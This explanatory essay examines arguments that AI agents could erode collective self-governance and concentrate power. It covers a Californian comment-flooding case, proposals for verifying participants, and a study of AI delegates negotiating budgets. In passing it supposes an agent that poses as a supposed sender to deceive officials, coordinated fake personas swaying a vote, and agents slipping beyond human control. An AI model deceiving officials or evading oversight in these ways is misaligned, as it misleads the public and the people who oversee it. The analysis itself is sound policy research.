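# How AI agents could weaken collective decisions and concentrate power

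## What the argument claims about AI agents

An AI agent is a software system, now usually built on a large language model, that pursues a goal over many steps and acts on the world with little human intervention. While a chatbot can tell a traveller which trains reach Vienna by Friday evening, an agent with access to the traveller's accounts can also choose a train, pay for it and write to the hotel. Much of the worry about agents is that they will break, pursue something their users never asked for, or be used by criminals. Researchers in algorithmic ethics and political philosophy have also warned that agents could harm a society as a whole even when each of them does what its user wants. Groups might deliberate less well, many separate judgements might turn out alike, and economic or political control might pass to a few people, or away from people altogether.

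Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) made an early version of the argument in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*. They wrote for a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, a field that had studied at length how automated decisions can wrong individuals, for instance in the courts or in hiring. They focused instead on what happens to a community's ability to run its affairs. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) restated the point in terms of alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. Their paper, *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, says that an agent can be perfectly aligned with its user and its developer and still be misaligned with society.

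### Four characteristics

Chan and colleagues do not try to draw a line between agents and everything else. They treat agency as a matter of degree and name four characteristics that raise it, especially in combination:

- Underspecification is the degree to which a system can reach a goal without its operators or designers spelling out how.
- Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world with no human in between.
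- Goal-directedness is the degree to which it behaves as if its makers had built or trained it to achieve one particular, quantifiable objective.
- Long-term planning is the degree to which it makes decisions that depend on one another over time in order to reach a goal, or makes predictions over a long period.

The argument's example is a literature review. Someone who uses a search engine types the queries, clicks on the results, reads the papers, follows up the bibliographies, takes notes and writes the text. The search engine provides a ranked list, and the person makes every decision about what to do with it.

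A chatbot falls somewhere in the middle. It can produce a passable summary from a one-line request, so the person can leave a good deal more unspecified. But after it answers, the person still decides whether to believe the summary, which references to look up and what goes into the document.

Given a topic, an agent searches for papers, picks the relevant ones, follows their references and compiles the review. Chan and colleagues write that the user would not need to specify which papers were relevant, and add in brackets that the user would not be able to. This inability matters for the rest of the argument, because the same feature that saves the user work also removes their say in which papers are used.

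The example is weakest on directness of impact, because a literature review changes nothing until somebody acts on it. If the agent also submitted the review to a public consultation in its user's name, all four characteristics would be high. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish agents from chatbots in roughly this way. They write that chatbots may affect society a great deal, but that those effects are "largely filtered through human agents".

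Chan and colleagues use "agency" in a narrow sense. Many factory robots run for long periods without an operator but do one fixed task inside one building, so they count as autonomous but not as agents. Calling a system an agent also implies nothing about whether it is conscious. People remain responsible for the harm it does, much as an employer can be liable for harm done by an employee it hired negligently.

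### From single delegations to a collective loss

The argument starts from competition. A less agentic system needs more human intervention, which costs money, so a company that delegates more than its rivals can expect to work more cheaply. It may also get better results, because a system that is free to choose its own method can search among solutions nobody would have thought to specify. Chan and colleagues cite a baffling move that helped AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The competitive pressure is stronger for armies, since one army's more agentic system may force its adversaries to follow. Researchers and governments also want the prestige of developing agentic systems. In 2023, hardly any regulation targeted the development of agents, and some agency could emerge from general improvements in capability without anyone designing it.

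Most of the argument depends on the next claim, that each party that delegates to an agent weighs its own gain against its own small share of the danger. Suppose a city uses an agent to sort planning applications, a bank uses one for small loans, and a newspaper uses one for readers' letters. All three save money, and all may be able to show a good record. None has much reason to ask how the public is affected when its applications, loans and letters all pass through such systems. Chan and colleagues likewise write that collective disempowerment may be a real risk and yet not be large enough to concern any single party.

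The argument concerns systemic harm, meaning harm that is embedded throughout society and often appears well after its cause. Many low-stakes decisions can add up to such harm. One example given is a rent-setting algorithm that may have helped to push up housing costs across the United States. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, makes the general point that a system of many agents can behave badly even when each component behaves well, so the whole system has to be assessed separately. The study also distinguishes sudden systemic failures, such as a blackout caused by an error in an AI-run power grid, from slow erosion on a large scale. The harms to collective decisions are mostly slow, which makes them harder to see and much harder to prove.

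Chan and colleagues argue that AI agents could erode collective self-governance, which is a community's capacity to decide together how to govern itself and its continuing practice of doing so. The community may be a village, a state or all of humanity.

People have long delegated tasks such as payroll to machines without losing any of their role as citizens. Many harmless delegations would add up to a loss of self-governance only under two conditions, which the argument does not always support. Some of the delegated tasks must be ones by which a community governs itself, or on which it depends heavily, and taking them back must be difficult. On the first condition, Chan and colleagues predict that agents will come to seem capable of handling important social functions with little intervention. On the second, they offer several reasons why people could lose control.

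These reasons belong to the first of two outcomes they describe, a diffusion of power away from humans. A society could hand over a function deliberately, for instance by letting an AI system set tax policy. Or competitive pressure could lead separate groups to each cede a bit more, until AI systems ran many things that nobody had decided to give them. Later writers have developed this gradual route into a separate argument. Either way, control is hard to keep. It is difficult to specify an objective that captures what people want. A system that has learned the right objective in one environment may do something very different in another. And an overseer who understands one decision may still not know what plan it is part of.

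The other outcome is that power becomes more concentrated. Chan and colleagues borrow the term "coding elite" from the sociologists Jenna Burrell and Marion Fourcade, who use it for a loose group of software developers, technology executives, investors and computer science professors who move easily between these roles. This group already holds power because it controls the algorithms that digital life runs on. Agents could add to that power in two ways. First, building more agentic systems has depended on using more computing power, data and parameters, and large industrial laboratories are the ones that can afford to do so. Second, agents could take over tasks that earlier algorithms could not, such as running a business or setting national economic policy, which would bring the elite's products into new parts of society.

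These two outcomes conflict more than the paper acknowledges. If a handful of executives can direct the agents that run an economy, humans still hold power, but very few of them do. If nobody can direct the agents, the executives have lost power along with everyone else. Both could happen in different places, or one after the other. But evidence of tight corporate control over agents supports the fear that power will concentrate and, in that domain and for the moment, counts against the fear that nobody will be able to direct the agents.

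### Knowing why decisions are made

For Chan and colleagues, self-governance requires both that somebody or something makes decisions and that people understand why those decisions are made. They take this idea from the philosopher Seth Lazar, who calls it the publicity requirement and states it more exactly in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022).

Lazar defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same in return. He defines governing as settling, implementing and enforcing the norms by which an institution works. Companies can govern as well as states, as when a social media platform polices speech. Whether such power is justified depends on what it is for, how its holders exercise it, and who holds it. The holders must pursue good ends, follow proper procedures that let people contest their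 decisions and hold them to account, and have authority, which Lazar grounds in democratic authorisation.

The publicity requirement follows from the questions of how and who. Reasonably competent members of the community must be able to determine that those who govern them do so legitimately and with proper authority. Lazar imagines a state that uses its power for good ends, but so secretly that no citizen could ever find out whether it follows its own rules. Citizens could not hold such a state to account, so it would fail the test of legitimacy despite its good ends. He also imagines a town that appoints a hundred litter wardens by a secret computerised draw and keeps no record. A warden then orders a passer-by to pick up some litter. The warden may well be telling the truth about the appointment but cannot prove it, and Lazar doubts that the order gives the passer-by any reason to obey.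 Authorisation works rather like consent, which carries little weight when people don't know what they are consenting to.

The requirement is modest in some respects. It applies only to governing power with high stakes, so it doesn't cover an agent that books its owner a hotel room. The explanation is owed mainly to the political community and only partly to the individual affected by a decision. Not every decision has to be explained, and it may be enough that the powerful could explain the decision system if citizens asked. Chan and colleagues suggest a broader requirement, since they write of understanding why decisions are made. Under Lazar's version, an agency could use a system whose individual decisions remain obscure, as long as competent citizens can establish who authorised it, what rules bind it and whether it follows them.

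Even the modest version could be hard for agents to meet. An auditor can test a fixed rule that software applies to one case at a time. But if an agent chooses its own method and pursues a plan across hundreds of linked decisions, the auditor has to reconstruct the plan to check whether the agent stays within its authority. Underspecification and long-term planning therefore make publicity difficult, in addition to the secrecy and complexity that Lazar finds in computational systems generally.

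### Two objections, and what has happened since

Chan and colleagues expected readers to object that capable agents were a long way off. They agreed that forecasts about AI had often been too optimistic, and that the language models of the time planned badly and had an unreliable understanding of the world. But they said their argument did not depend on a breakthrough. Performance had risen predictably with computing power and data, and more of both seemed likely to yield systems appreciably more agentic than those of 2023. They also considered the objection that, even if agents arrived, nobody would deploy them because they failed so often. They answered that hype and investment were stronger than caution, as repeated cycles of deployment and failure had already shown.

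Recent evidence supports the reply. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and office work, and found that its weekly active users increased more than fivefold between January and June 2026. Over about the same period, the share of individual Codex users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced human more than eight hours, as estimated by an automated classifier, rose nearly tenfold. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues work for OpenAI or took payment from it, and a request for a day's work does not prove that Codex did the work well. Still, the rise in such requests suggests that Codex can plan to some extent, because people would not keep delegating whole days of work to a system that could not plan at all.

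Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, has evidence on directness of impact in particular. Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, collected 177,436 tools that agents can call through the Model Context Protocol, the main open standard for connecting agents to other software. He sorted them by whether they let an agent read data, reason about it or change something outside itself. Tools of the last kind, which edit files, send emails or move money, went from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. (Use here means downloads, since nobody can observe from outside how often agents call a tool.)

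The objection still holds in one respect, which is that agent use is not yet widespread. In June 2026 fewer than 1% of active individual users of OpenAI's two products had used Codex in the previous four weeks; the rest used only ChatGPT. Among users with business accounts the share was 17.3%. But measured in tokens, the small units of text that a model produces, Codex accounted for 16.5% of the output for individuals and 63.3% for organisations, so a minority delegates very heavily. Johnston and colleagues also warn that the two products overlap, as ChatGPT has some agentic functions and some people only chat with Codex. Programming is the dominant use everywhere, and in Stein's data software work accounts for 67% of the tools and 90% of the downloads. Most of the tools in that data that act on the world serve medium-stakes tasks. This evidence does not yet show a society that has delegated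 its public business to agents, and in March 2026 Stein judged the structural risks "mostly theoretical".

Another critic might say the argument implies that technology is destiny. If agents are coming regardless, nobody is to blame for building them and nobody has reason to stop. The critic may add that this blames machines for harms that have social causes. Chan and colleagues reply that a person can campaign to ban some uses of agents while studying how to limit the damage if the campaign fails. This is true, but it justifies their research and does less to answer the objection to the argument. Their stronger answer is that ceding power to agents would result from collective human decisions. The pressure they describe comes from competition, and rules can change the terms of competition, as fishing quotas do for fleets that would otherwise overfish. They suggest barring systems above a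 certain threshold of agency from sectors like energy, finance or criminal justice. The paper gives little reason for confidence that governments would agree on a threshold while each fears falling behind.

### Few models, and three claims to test

The number of AI agents is growing much faster than the number of models they run on. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documents 30 prominent general-purpose agents available at the end of 2025. Apart from those by Chinese developers, which use their own models, almost all relied on three model families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. A price rise, outage or fault in one family could therefore affect many products at once. The Index covers selected well-known products and does not measure market share, and 9 of the 30 agents let customers choose between model providers. Staufer and colleagues think this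 choice may reduce lock-in, where switching suppliers takes too much money or effort to be worth it. It adds less variety if customers are always choosing among the same few families.

Because of this dependence, Clatterbuck and colleagues claim that if a few companies and models dominate, decisions that millions of different people used to make "may now be made, in effect, by just a few". Chan and colleagues never quite make this claim. Even if the few models decide rather well, a society may lose the disagreement by which people notice mistakes.

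So "weaker collective self-governance" covers at least three claims, and evidence for one may not support another. Each claim also counts against agents only if chatbots or older software would not have caused the same harm just as effectively.

Testing the claim that agents make deliberation worse requires comparing what a group heard, understood or decided with agents involved to what it would have without them. A large number of agent submissions is not enough to show that deliberation got worse. Stein mentions that agents could flood government websites meant for human use. This would be a nuisance, but if officials recognise the machine-written submissions and set them aside, their decision may be no worse than before. Stronger evidence would be that real participants were crowded out, that officials misjudged public opinion, or that members of a group came away knowing less about each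 other's reasons.

To test whether AI agents make judgement more uniform, researchers need to measure how often the agents' mistakes coincide. Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse one sound applicant in ten. If their errors are independent, all three will refuse the same sound applicant only once in a thousand cases (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), but if they all follow one model and make identical errors, this will happen once in ten. An audit of one lender at a time would miss the difference, because each lender's own error rate is the same either way. Human loan officers share prejudices, so their errors aren't fully independent either, and the evidence has to show that agents' errors overlap more than those of the people they replace. Counting model families isn't enough to show this, since two agents with the same model may have different instructions, tools and data.

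Showing that AI agents concentrate power requires evidence that control has moved, meaning a change in who can set the terms, who can refuse them, and who can reverse a decision once agents have carried it out. Large market shares suggest such a change but don't prove it. There must also be evidence that agents caused the change, because software was centralising power well before they arrived. Lazar observes that any program does this as more people come to rely on it, so a dominant company with a popular agent proves little by itself. The claim that power diffuses away from humans is harder still to establish. It requires finding a function that agents perform and that no person or organisation could take back without unacceptable losses, rather than one that nobody has yet made the effort to take back.

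## A flood of AI-assisted comments on a Californian air rule

In June 2025 the board of an air-quality regulator in Southern California voted 7–5 against two rules that would have steered households from gas heaters towards electric ones. Before the vote, the board received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, whereas most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten comments. The emails came through a company that advertises AI tools. The case is one of the better documented of its kind, but it is weaker evidence that AI can drown out the public than politicians and campaigners have suggested in treating it as proof. No AI agent seems to have been involved.

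The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. Its staff had worked on the rules for nearly two years, according to the February 2026 Los Angeles Times investigation *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments*. The rules would have set rising sales targets for electric furnaces and water heaters and put a fee on new gas ones, starting at $50 for a water heater and $100 for a furnace. They would not have banned gas heaters. The district estimated that cleaner air would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths.

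Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, ran the email campaign and hired CiviClick, a company in Washington, D.C., to carry it out. He and CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, described the work with some pride in *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*, a sponsored interview in the trade magazine Campaigns and Elections. CiviClick contacted more than half a million people in its database. Halfway through, the district amended the rules, and its staff objected that people were commenting on the old version, so the campaign started again and collected three times as many messages. If the total of 20,000 covers both rounds, about 5,000 came in the first and 15,000 in the second, and some people may be counted twice. A total of 20,000 messages from half a million contacts is a response rate of about 4%, which is not by itself a reason to suspect that senders were invented.

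Klink has not said who paid. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra. Sempra owns Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules.

### Five replies

Some of the emails looked odd to the district's staff. One thanked Wayne Nastri, the district's executive officer, for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Several came from a single CiviClick address under different names, though that would also be expected of a platform that sends messages on behalf of its users. Takemura reports these details in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, an article for the energy news site Canary Media. She also reports that, to verify identities, staff wrote to 172 people whose names were on the comments. Five replied, of whom two said they had sent a message and three said they knew nothing about it.

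Mary Nichols, a former chair of California's state air board, wrote in a Los Angeles Times opinion piece that a majority of those who replied had denied sending the comments. That is accurate, but she also called the whole flood fake, and five replies cannot support that. Even if the five were a random draw from all the senders, a 95% confidence interval for the share who knew nothing about their email would run from about 15% to about 95%. They were hardly a random draw, since people angry to find their name on a stranger's letter have more reason to reply than people who dimly remember clicking a button. The number of false emails could be anywhere from 3 out of 172 (under 2%), if all 167 people who didn't reply had sent theirs, to 170 (almost 99%), if none of them had. The district drew no conclusion about the batch as a whole.

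It is also unclear whether AI wrote any of the emails. After the Los Angeles Times published its story, Clevinger told the paper that AI had not written the letters in this campaign, although CiviClick offers such a tool and was using it in others. He suggested that the three people might have forgotten their messages after nearly a year. He cited confidentiality agreements and would not explain how CiviClick had produced the comments or found the people. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, told Takemura that he was "highly skeptical" of the denial. CiviClick's records of who agreed to what, and when, would probably settle both questions.

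Later accounts have exaggerated the story. A legislative analysis by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1159* (2026), quotes a state senator referring to at least 20,000 comments "generated by AI". It also quotes a letter in which associations of cities and counties say that "many" people told the district's staff they were unaware of the messages, though the staff had heard this from three people.

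Environmental groups asked the state attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate. In California Environmental Voters' *Advocates Call on CA Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate*, one of the groups also announced a tool that residents could use to search the comments for their own names. No formal investigation had begun when Takemura wrote in the spring of 2026.

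### Whether the emails changed the vote

People inside the district told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. Klink said that CiviClick's work "made the ultimate difference". Neither statement is strong evidence. The insiders are anonymous, and it is unclear whether any of them had a vote. Klink was speaking in what amounts to an advertisement for CiviClick, and consultants have a strong incentive to credit their own campaigns for a win.

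The vote was close enough for the emails to have mattered. Clevinger claims to have won by one vote, but that is not quite right. If one of the seven members who voted against the rules had changed sides, the result would have been a tie, and if two had, the rules would have had a majority. The emails therefore needed to sway only two people, but other influences could also have swayed them. Southern California Gas and its allies had spent months urging mayors and other officials to write letters, testify and pass resolutions against the rules. Klink himself told the Los Angeles Times that almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups had opposed them. Some of the board's members are elected county supervisors, who might well listen to the local governments around them. Janet Nguyen, who voted against the rules, said that they would penalise people by making appliances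 more expensive, an objection she could have had without the emails. Supporters of the rules had also sent thousands of comments.

The evidence that the emails influenced the board would be stronger if a member had supported the rules until the emails arrived, or had cited their number as a reason. Takemura reports no such case, and the district's spokeswoman would not comment on the campaign's influence. Also, if most residents did dislike the fees, the emails may have given the board a roughly correct impression, though by dubious means.

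A campaign in North Carolina suggests that volume alone does not bring success. In 2025 the pipeline company Williams sought local support for an expansion there, and a third party hired CiviClick on its behalf. Soraghan (2025) reports in *How mass emails eroded support for a North Carolina pipeline* that Dan Besse, a county commissioner, grew suspicious when he saw an email from an address beginning with "sexdemon". Two commissioners wrote back to apparent constituents and learned that they had sent nothing. The emails may have reduced support for the company, as Soraghan's title implies.

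A much smaller campaign in the San Francisco Bay Area was followed by a result that its backers wanted. Green (2026) reports in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* that a business group, the Bay Area Council, paid for at least 85 letters that a software company sent about a rule on gas water heaters. Ten people named as senders of such letters told the San Francisco Chronicle that they had never sent them. Staff at the local air district recommended delaying the rule by a year. Green also found that the oil company Chevron had given the council about $150,000 in the quarter when it was campaigning, though the council would not say what the money was for. So few letters are unlikely to have swayed the staff by their number. They may have helped by drawing attention to the cost to homeowners, or the council's ordinary lobbying may have led to the recommendation.

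### Effort as a limit and a signal

The emails expose a weakness in how public bodies listen to people, whether or not they affected this vote. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, treats an institution as a loop with three stages. In the input stage, people tell the institution what they want by voting, commenting, suing or protesting. In the processing stage, officials sort and weigh these demands, then decide. In the feedback stage, they announce the decision and explain it in a form people can understand, contest and use the next time they take part. The loop works only if comments have some effect on decisions and the reasons are clear enough for people to object to them.

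Writing a comment takes time, which has kept the number of comments to roughly what staff could read. Officials have also been able to treat that effort as a sign of how much the writer cares. Christopher Cabaldon, the state senator who brought the South Coast case to the legislature, made this second point in Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, asking how a mayor or a senator is to know what matters to the public if AI cuts the effort to zero.

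A rough calculation illustrates the loss of the first function. Suppose a member of staff needs three minutes to read an email and note what it asks for. Reading 20,000 emails would then take 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work for one person. Writing them all by hand, at twenty minutes each, would have taken residents more than 6,600 hours. A language model can cut the writing time to almost nothing, but staff would still need 1,000 hours to read the emails.

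Traditional form letters were easier to handle because staff could read one and count the rest. CiviClick advertises a message generator that randomises the wording and offers unlimited subject lines, according to Wilkins's *Barrage of Emails From AI Politics Platform Defeats Clean Air Initiative*. The company claims that legislative staff are 86% less likely to flag these messages as form emails, according to Carolina Political Review's *A Fossil Fuel Company Attempted to Fake a Grassroots Movement* (2025). If this works, staff can't group the letters, so they have to read them all or give up trying.

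Overloaded staff might just count the emails, which rewards whoever sends the most, or let AI sort them, in which case the software's errors can determine who is heard. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe this as a congestion game, in which each group does best by sending more and everyone ends up with a slower channel. They acknowledge that people can congest a public office without AI. After the 2020 election, activists sent local election offices so many requests for public records that Maricopa County in Arizona had to divert substantial staff time from running elections.

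AI-written comments can mislead officials even when every commenter is real. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues imagine a consultation with strong identity checks in which almost everybody uses AI to write. Officials who take a long, well-argued letter as a sign of knowledge or strong feeling will then often be wrong. A separate problem is that the letters may resemble one another, because chatbots can narrow the range of ideas that people express. At the feedback stage, when a board member gives cost as the reason for a vote, residents cannot tell whether a flood of emails also influenced it, and it is hard to contest an influence that nobody has admitted.

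### What an agent would add

People chose the South Coast campaign's target and message, raised the money, and began again when the rules changed. They operated CiviClick, a mass-messaging tool. Planning Magazine reports that many people believe agentic AI affected the vote, but the district has not definitively concluded that AI generated the comments.

An agent would mainly save labour. Clevinger called the outreach gruelling and said the struggle lasted six months. If a client could tell an agent to defeat the rules, the agent might monitor the district's agenda, spot an amendment on the day it appeared, rewrite every message to fit and concentrate on the board members who seemed undecided. The underspecification and long-term planning that Chan and colleagues describe would matter here. An agent could also answer officials' queries. Officials in both California and North Carolina tested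 the emails by writing back to the supposed senders, and the test was informative because real people replied and were surprised. An agent that had set up the email accounts itself would receive the query and could confirm, posing as the supposed sender, that it had sent the comment.

Schroeder and colleagues warned in the journal *Science* in 2026 about coordinated AI personas, invented people that an operator runs as a group. *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (Altman, 2026) describes a fictional example set in 2029, in which an AI system drafts a citizens' initiative on deporting migrants and organises the collection of signatures. Supporters of the initiative then fill thousands of online forums with imaginary mothers, soldiers and factory workers who argue in flawless local dialect. The initiative passes with 58% of the vote.

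There is some evidence that parts of this are possible. Altman, a political scientist, reports that persona bots and synthetic content appeared on an unprecedented scale in India's 2024 general election. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues note that tools for detecting AI text perform worse when the text has been paraphrased or lightly edited. But Altman's real examples are less alarming than his fictional one. He writes only that a fabricated recording may have swayed Slovakia's 2023 election. He also says that the 2016 Brexit vote "saw similar dynamics", but that was years before chatbots could sustain an argument. And Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that direct persuasion by the media has historically had modest effects on people's opinions. In a public consultation, though, personas could succeed without persuading anyone, by giving officials a false idea of what the public already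 thinks.

### Who gains from easier comments

The effort that Cabaldon wants to preserve was never a fair measure of public feeling, because it also depends on people's spare time and confidence. Sanchez (2026), in *What the data center votes mean for public engagement*, cites a study of 115 Californian cities which found that people who speak at public hearings are older, whiter, more often male and more likely to own a home than the average resident. A parent who works nights may care more about smog than a retired homeowner does and still never speak at a hearing.

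AI can help some people take part in public decisions who were previously kept out. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says it can help them draft comments, prepare testimony and request records, and thinks this may be especially valuable to people with disabilities. The committee also describes Objector, a British service that searches planning applications for grounds to object and writes letters and speeches for its users. Hannah and Paul George designed it after spending, by their estimate, hundreds of hours trying to navigate the planning process to oppose the conversion of a building near their home into a mosque. Easier participation helps people whether or not one likes their cause. Experts have warned that such services could bring the British planning system to a halt.

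Klink makes a similar case for his own campaign, saying it informed residents about rules they had barely heard of and made it easy for them to respond. If most of the 20,000 people knowingly agreed to the emails, he has a point. But while AI makes writing easier for everybody, organised groups still have advantages that the parent on night shifts lacks, such as a database of half a million contacts and the money to use it.

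### Narrowing the channel

Ireland's Office of the Commissioner for Environmental Information, which handles appeals over requests for environmental information, has already stopped accepting appeals by email. Since April 2026 it has taken them only through its website or by post, according to TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026). In internal messages, officials complained of AI-written appeals so long that staff risked missing the point. The web form limits the number of words, but one official observed that people could paste AI text into it just as easily. Others worried about accessibility and about appellants who were not "tech savvy".

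The office told TheStory.ie that it had no evidence of a risk from automated appeals. It complained instead about inaccurate and padded letters from people who used AI to help them write, some of whom may be unable to take part without it. An appeal costs €50, so a flood of 20,000 would cost its organiser €1 million. The fee is probably a much better defence than the web form, but it also deters people with little money. People can still appeal by post, and an access officer helps those with disabilities, but anyone who can manage an email and struggles with web forms has lost the easiest way to appeal. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues expect overloaded agencies to add complicated formats and paid fast lanes, which would shift influence towards people who can cope with them.

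The South Coast district's spokeswoman had said that no clear rule let it exclude AI-generated comments, according to ZDNet Korea. California's governor signed Cabaldon's bill on 30 September 2026, after final votes of 74–0 in the Assembly and 37–0 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026). Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), AI systems and autonomous agents are not persons or members of the public in the state's laws on open meetings, public records and rulemaking. People may still use AI for their own comments if they send roughly as many as a person ordinarily would. The law also forbids knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person has contacted a government agency.

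The bill would probably not have stopped the South Coast campaign. If Clevinger is telling the truth and AI did not write the emails, the ban on AI-assisted pretence would probably not apply, even if some of the names were false. The limit on volume seems to apply to each person separately, so 20,000 residents could each let a platform send one email without exceeding it. According to the committee's analysis, no agency was treating AI systems as people anyway, which made the bill's effect unclear. Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the bill because they feared that officials would have to question people to find out who had used AI, or could dismiss an unwelcome request by declaring that a machine had sent it.

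### Other ways to hear the public

The South Coast district is considering a secure portal that would verify that a person is behind every comment. The strictest version is proof of personhood, a credential showing that an account belongs to one living person who has no other account, ideally without revealing who that person is. This would block invented personas and make it much harder to use a resident's name without their knowledge. But a comment still wouldn't show that its sender had made an effort, and any campaign whose senders had consented would get through. The check could also take away people's anonymity, since Californians may comment at local public meetings under an alias. Kelly Hickler, a planning consultant, recommends small checks such as asking for a postcode, because people worry about data leaks. Such checks would deter few residents, but AI agents could pass them too.

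Officials could instead choose participants by lot. If the district had drawn a hundred residents at random from its four counties and asked them to hear both sides, sending more emails would not have given anyone a seat. The panel could also have included people who never attend hearings. But a small panel can leave out people with relevant knowledge, such as a heating engineer who knows why a target cannot work. The organisers gain influence by briefing the members, and if an AI mediator helps the members reach agreement, its makers gain influence too.

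In a third approach, participants vote for or against short statements instead of writing letters. Software groups people who vote alike and looks for statements with support across the groups. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues consider this far more resistant to flooding than open comments, because submitting a thousand versions of one argument gives it no extra weight. But fake accounts can also vote, and enough of them could form their own group. The draft therefore concludes that voting on statements and random selection both depend on proof of personhood. This is convincing for an online vote, but for a panel that meets in person, having a list of residents and checking their identity cards should be enough.

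Sanchez points out that the best-verified form of public comment is probably the ballot, where each registered voter counts once. In November 2026, American voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose to limit development in 40 of them. But voters cannot use a yes-or-no ballot to work out a noise limit for a data centre, nor could they have used one to work out how quickly the sales targets for electric heaters should rise.

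## Agents that argue and agree in people's place

Residents who want a say in how quickly sales targets for electric heaters rise would need to discuss costs, smog and timing with one another, but few have the time. One possible solution is a delegate agent, an AI agent that speaks, votes or negotiates for a particular person. If delegate agents worked well, thousands of people could be represented in discussions they don't attend.

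Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested this idea at Google DeepMind. They think delegates would be most useful where there are more discussions than anyone could join, where the topic takes training to follow, or where the discussion depends on information that companies and governments cannot readily share. The last case is hard to reconcile with Lazar's publicity requirement, because people who aren't allowed to see the information can't check how their delegates interpreted it.

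### How the delegates work

A delegate first interviews the person it will represent. It describes a topic, asks how the person would divide a budget among four priorities, then asks two follow-up questions. On AI and privacy, for example, the money could go towards requiring consent before companies use personal data, limiting government surveillance, collecting as little data as possible, or giving people control of their data and payment for its use. The delegate does not ask for percentages, so it has to work out from ordinary conversation how much each priority matters to them.

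Five delegates then meet in a text chat, where each sends one message per round. After every round, another AI system, the Policy Writer, drafts a budget that is supposed to reflect what they said. The version with human participants had three rounds, and the third draft was final. The delegates' instructions forbid them to attribute views to people who never expressed them, or to accept or reject a proposal on anyone's behalf. But a delegate may change the position it argues for if the discussion undermines the reasons of the person it represents. That person never has to approve the final budget.

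Before the budget experiment, Anthis and colleagues ran a version in which delegates wrote rules for AI swarms, which are large groups of agents working together. The delegates represented personas, fictional Americans whom a language model played from invented life stories. They agreed so readily that all 1,000 discussions ended at the earliest point allowed. In 90% of cases a persona found the rule it most wanted in its own group's policy, but in 69% of cases it also found that rule in the policy of a group where it had no delegate. The policies resembled each other, and 916 of the 1,000 required human approval for some kind of action. Budgets force more disagreement because money for one priority has to come from another.

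### How much a delegate achieves

Anthis and colleagues scored each delegate by comparing the group's final budget with the one the delegate's persona had chosen before the discussion. They added up the differences, halved the total and subtracted the result from 100. Suppose a persona wants to divide the money 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group settles on 25 for each priority. The differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15, which total 40, so the score is 80. The group could have settled on this even split without considering anyone's preferences, so a high score by itself is little evidence that a delegate succeeded.

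In 6,000 discussions among versions of Google's Gemini model, the average score was 74.99 for groups where a persona had a delegate and 68.77 for groups discussing the same topic where it had none. Having a delegate therefore added about six points.

In their main experiment, Anthis and colleagues randomly varied the delegates' instructions across 5,947 discussions, using models from five developers. Delegates had more influence when they were instructed to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their persona's preferred percentages. They also had more influence when they spoke later in the round. Whether they argued by logic or emotional appeal made no detectable difference.

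Some of these effects were large compared with the six points gained from having a delegate at all. In the Gemini discussions, every ten extra words per message added 0.36 points, or about 3.4 points over the tested range of 5 to 100 words. Exaggerating a persona's demands worked no better than stating them honestly, and in the main experiment it worked worse.

Delegates running on Claude Opus 5 also had more influence than those on any of the other four models, and delegates running on Mistral Large had less. Two people with the same opinions could therefore get different results because their agents came from different companies, and if the more persuasive agents cost more, richer people would have more influence. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that people who learn which instructions work could manipulate the outcome. If everyone learned them, the advantages might cancel out, and the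 discussion would consist of long messages from stubborn agents.

### What 746 people thought of it

Anthis and colleagues also recruited 746 Americans through an online panel, with quotas for age, gender, race and political affiliation. Each participant tried three processes in random order: sending a delegate, joining the discussion themselves, and telling their views to a single AI system that then wrote the budget alone. On a scale from 1 to 10, they rated taking part directly 7.6 on average, sending a delegate 6.9 and the single AI system 6.1.

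According to the study's headline figure, delegates recovered 68% of the satisfaction people lost when they left matters to a single AI system instead of taking part. That matches the results of one questionnaire. The same calculation gives about 58% when participants compared the three processes side by side, and 40% for the ratings they gave while each process was running. Delegates recovered more of the gap in fairness, 82%, and the remaining difference could be due to chance.

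None of the participants talked to another human. In "direct discussion", one person joined four AI agents playing personas, and some participants found the discussion hard to keep up with. The study therefore doesn't show how delegates compare with a meeting of citizens. Participants split evenly when asked which of the two they would prefer. Anthis and colleagues measured how closely budgets matched preferences for the simulated personas but not for the human participants, who instead rated their satisfaction and the fairness of the process. The human participants generally agreed that their delegates had represented them accurately.

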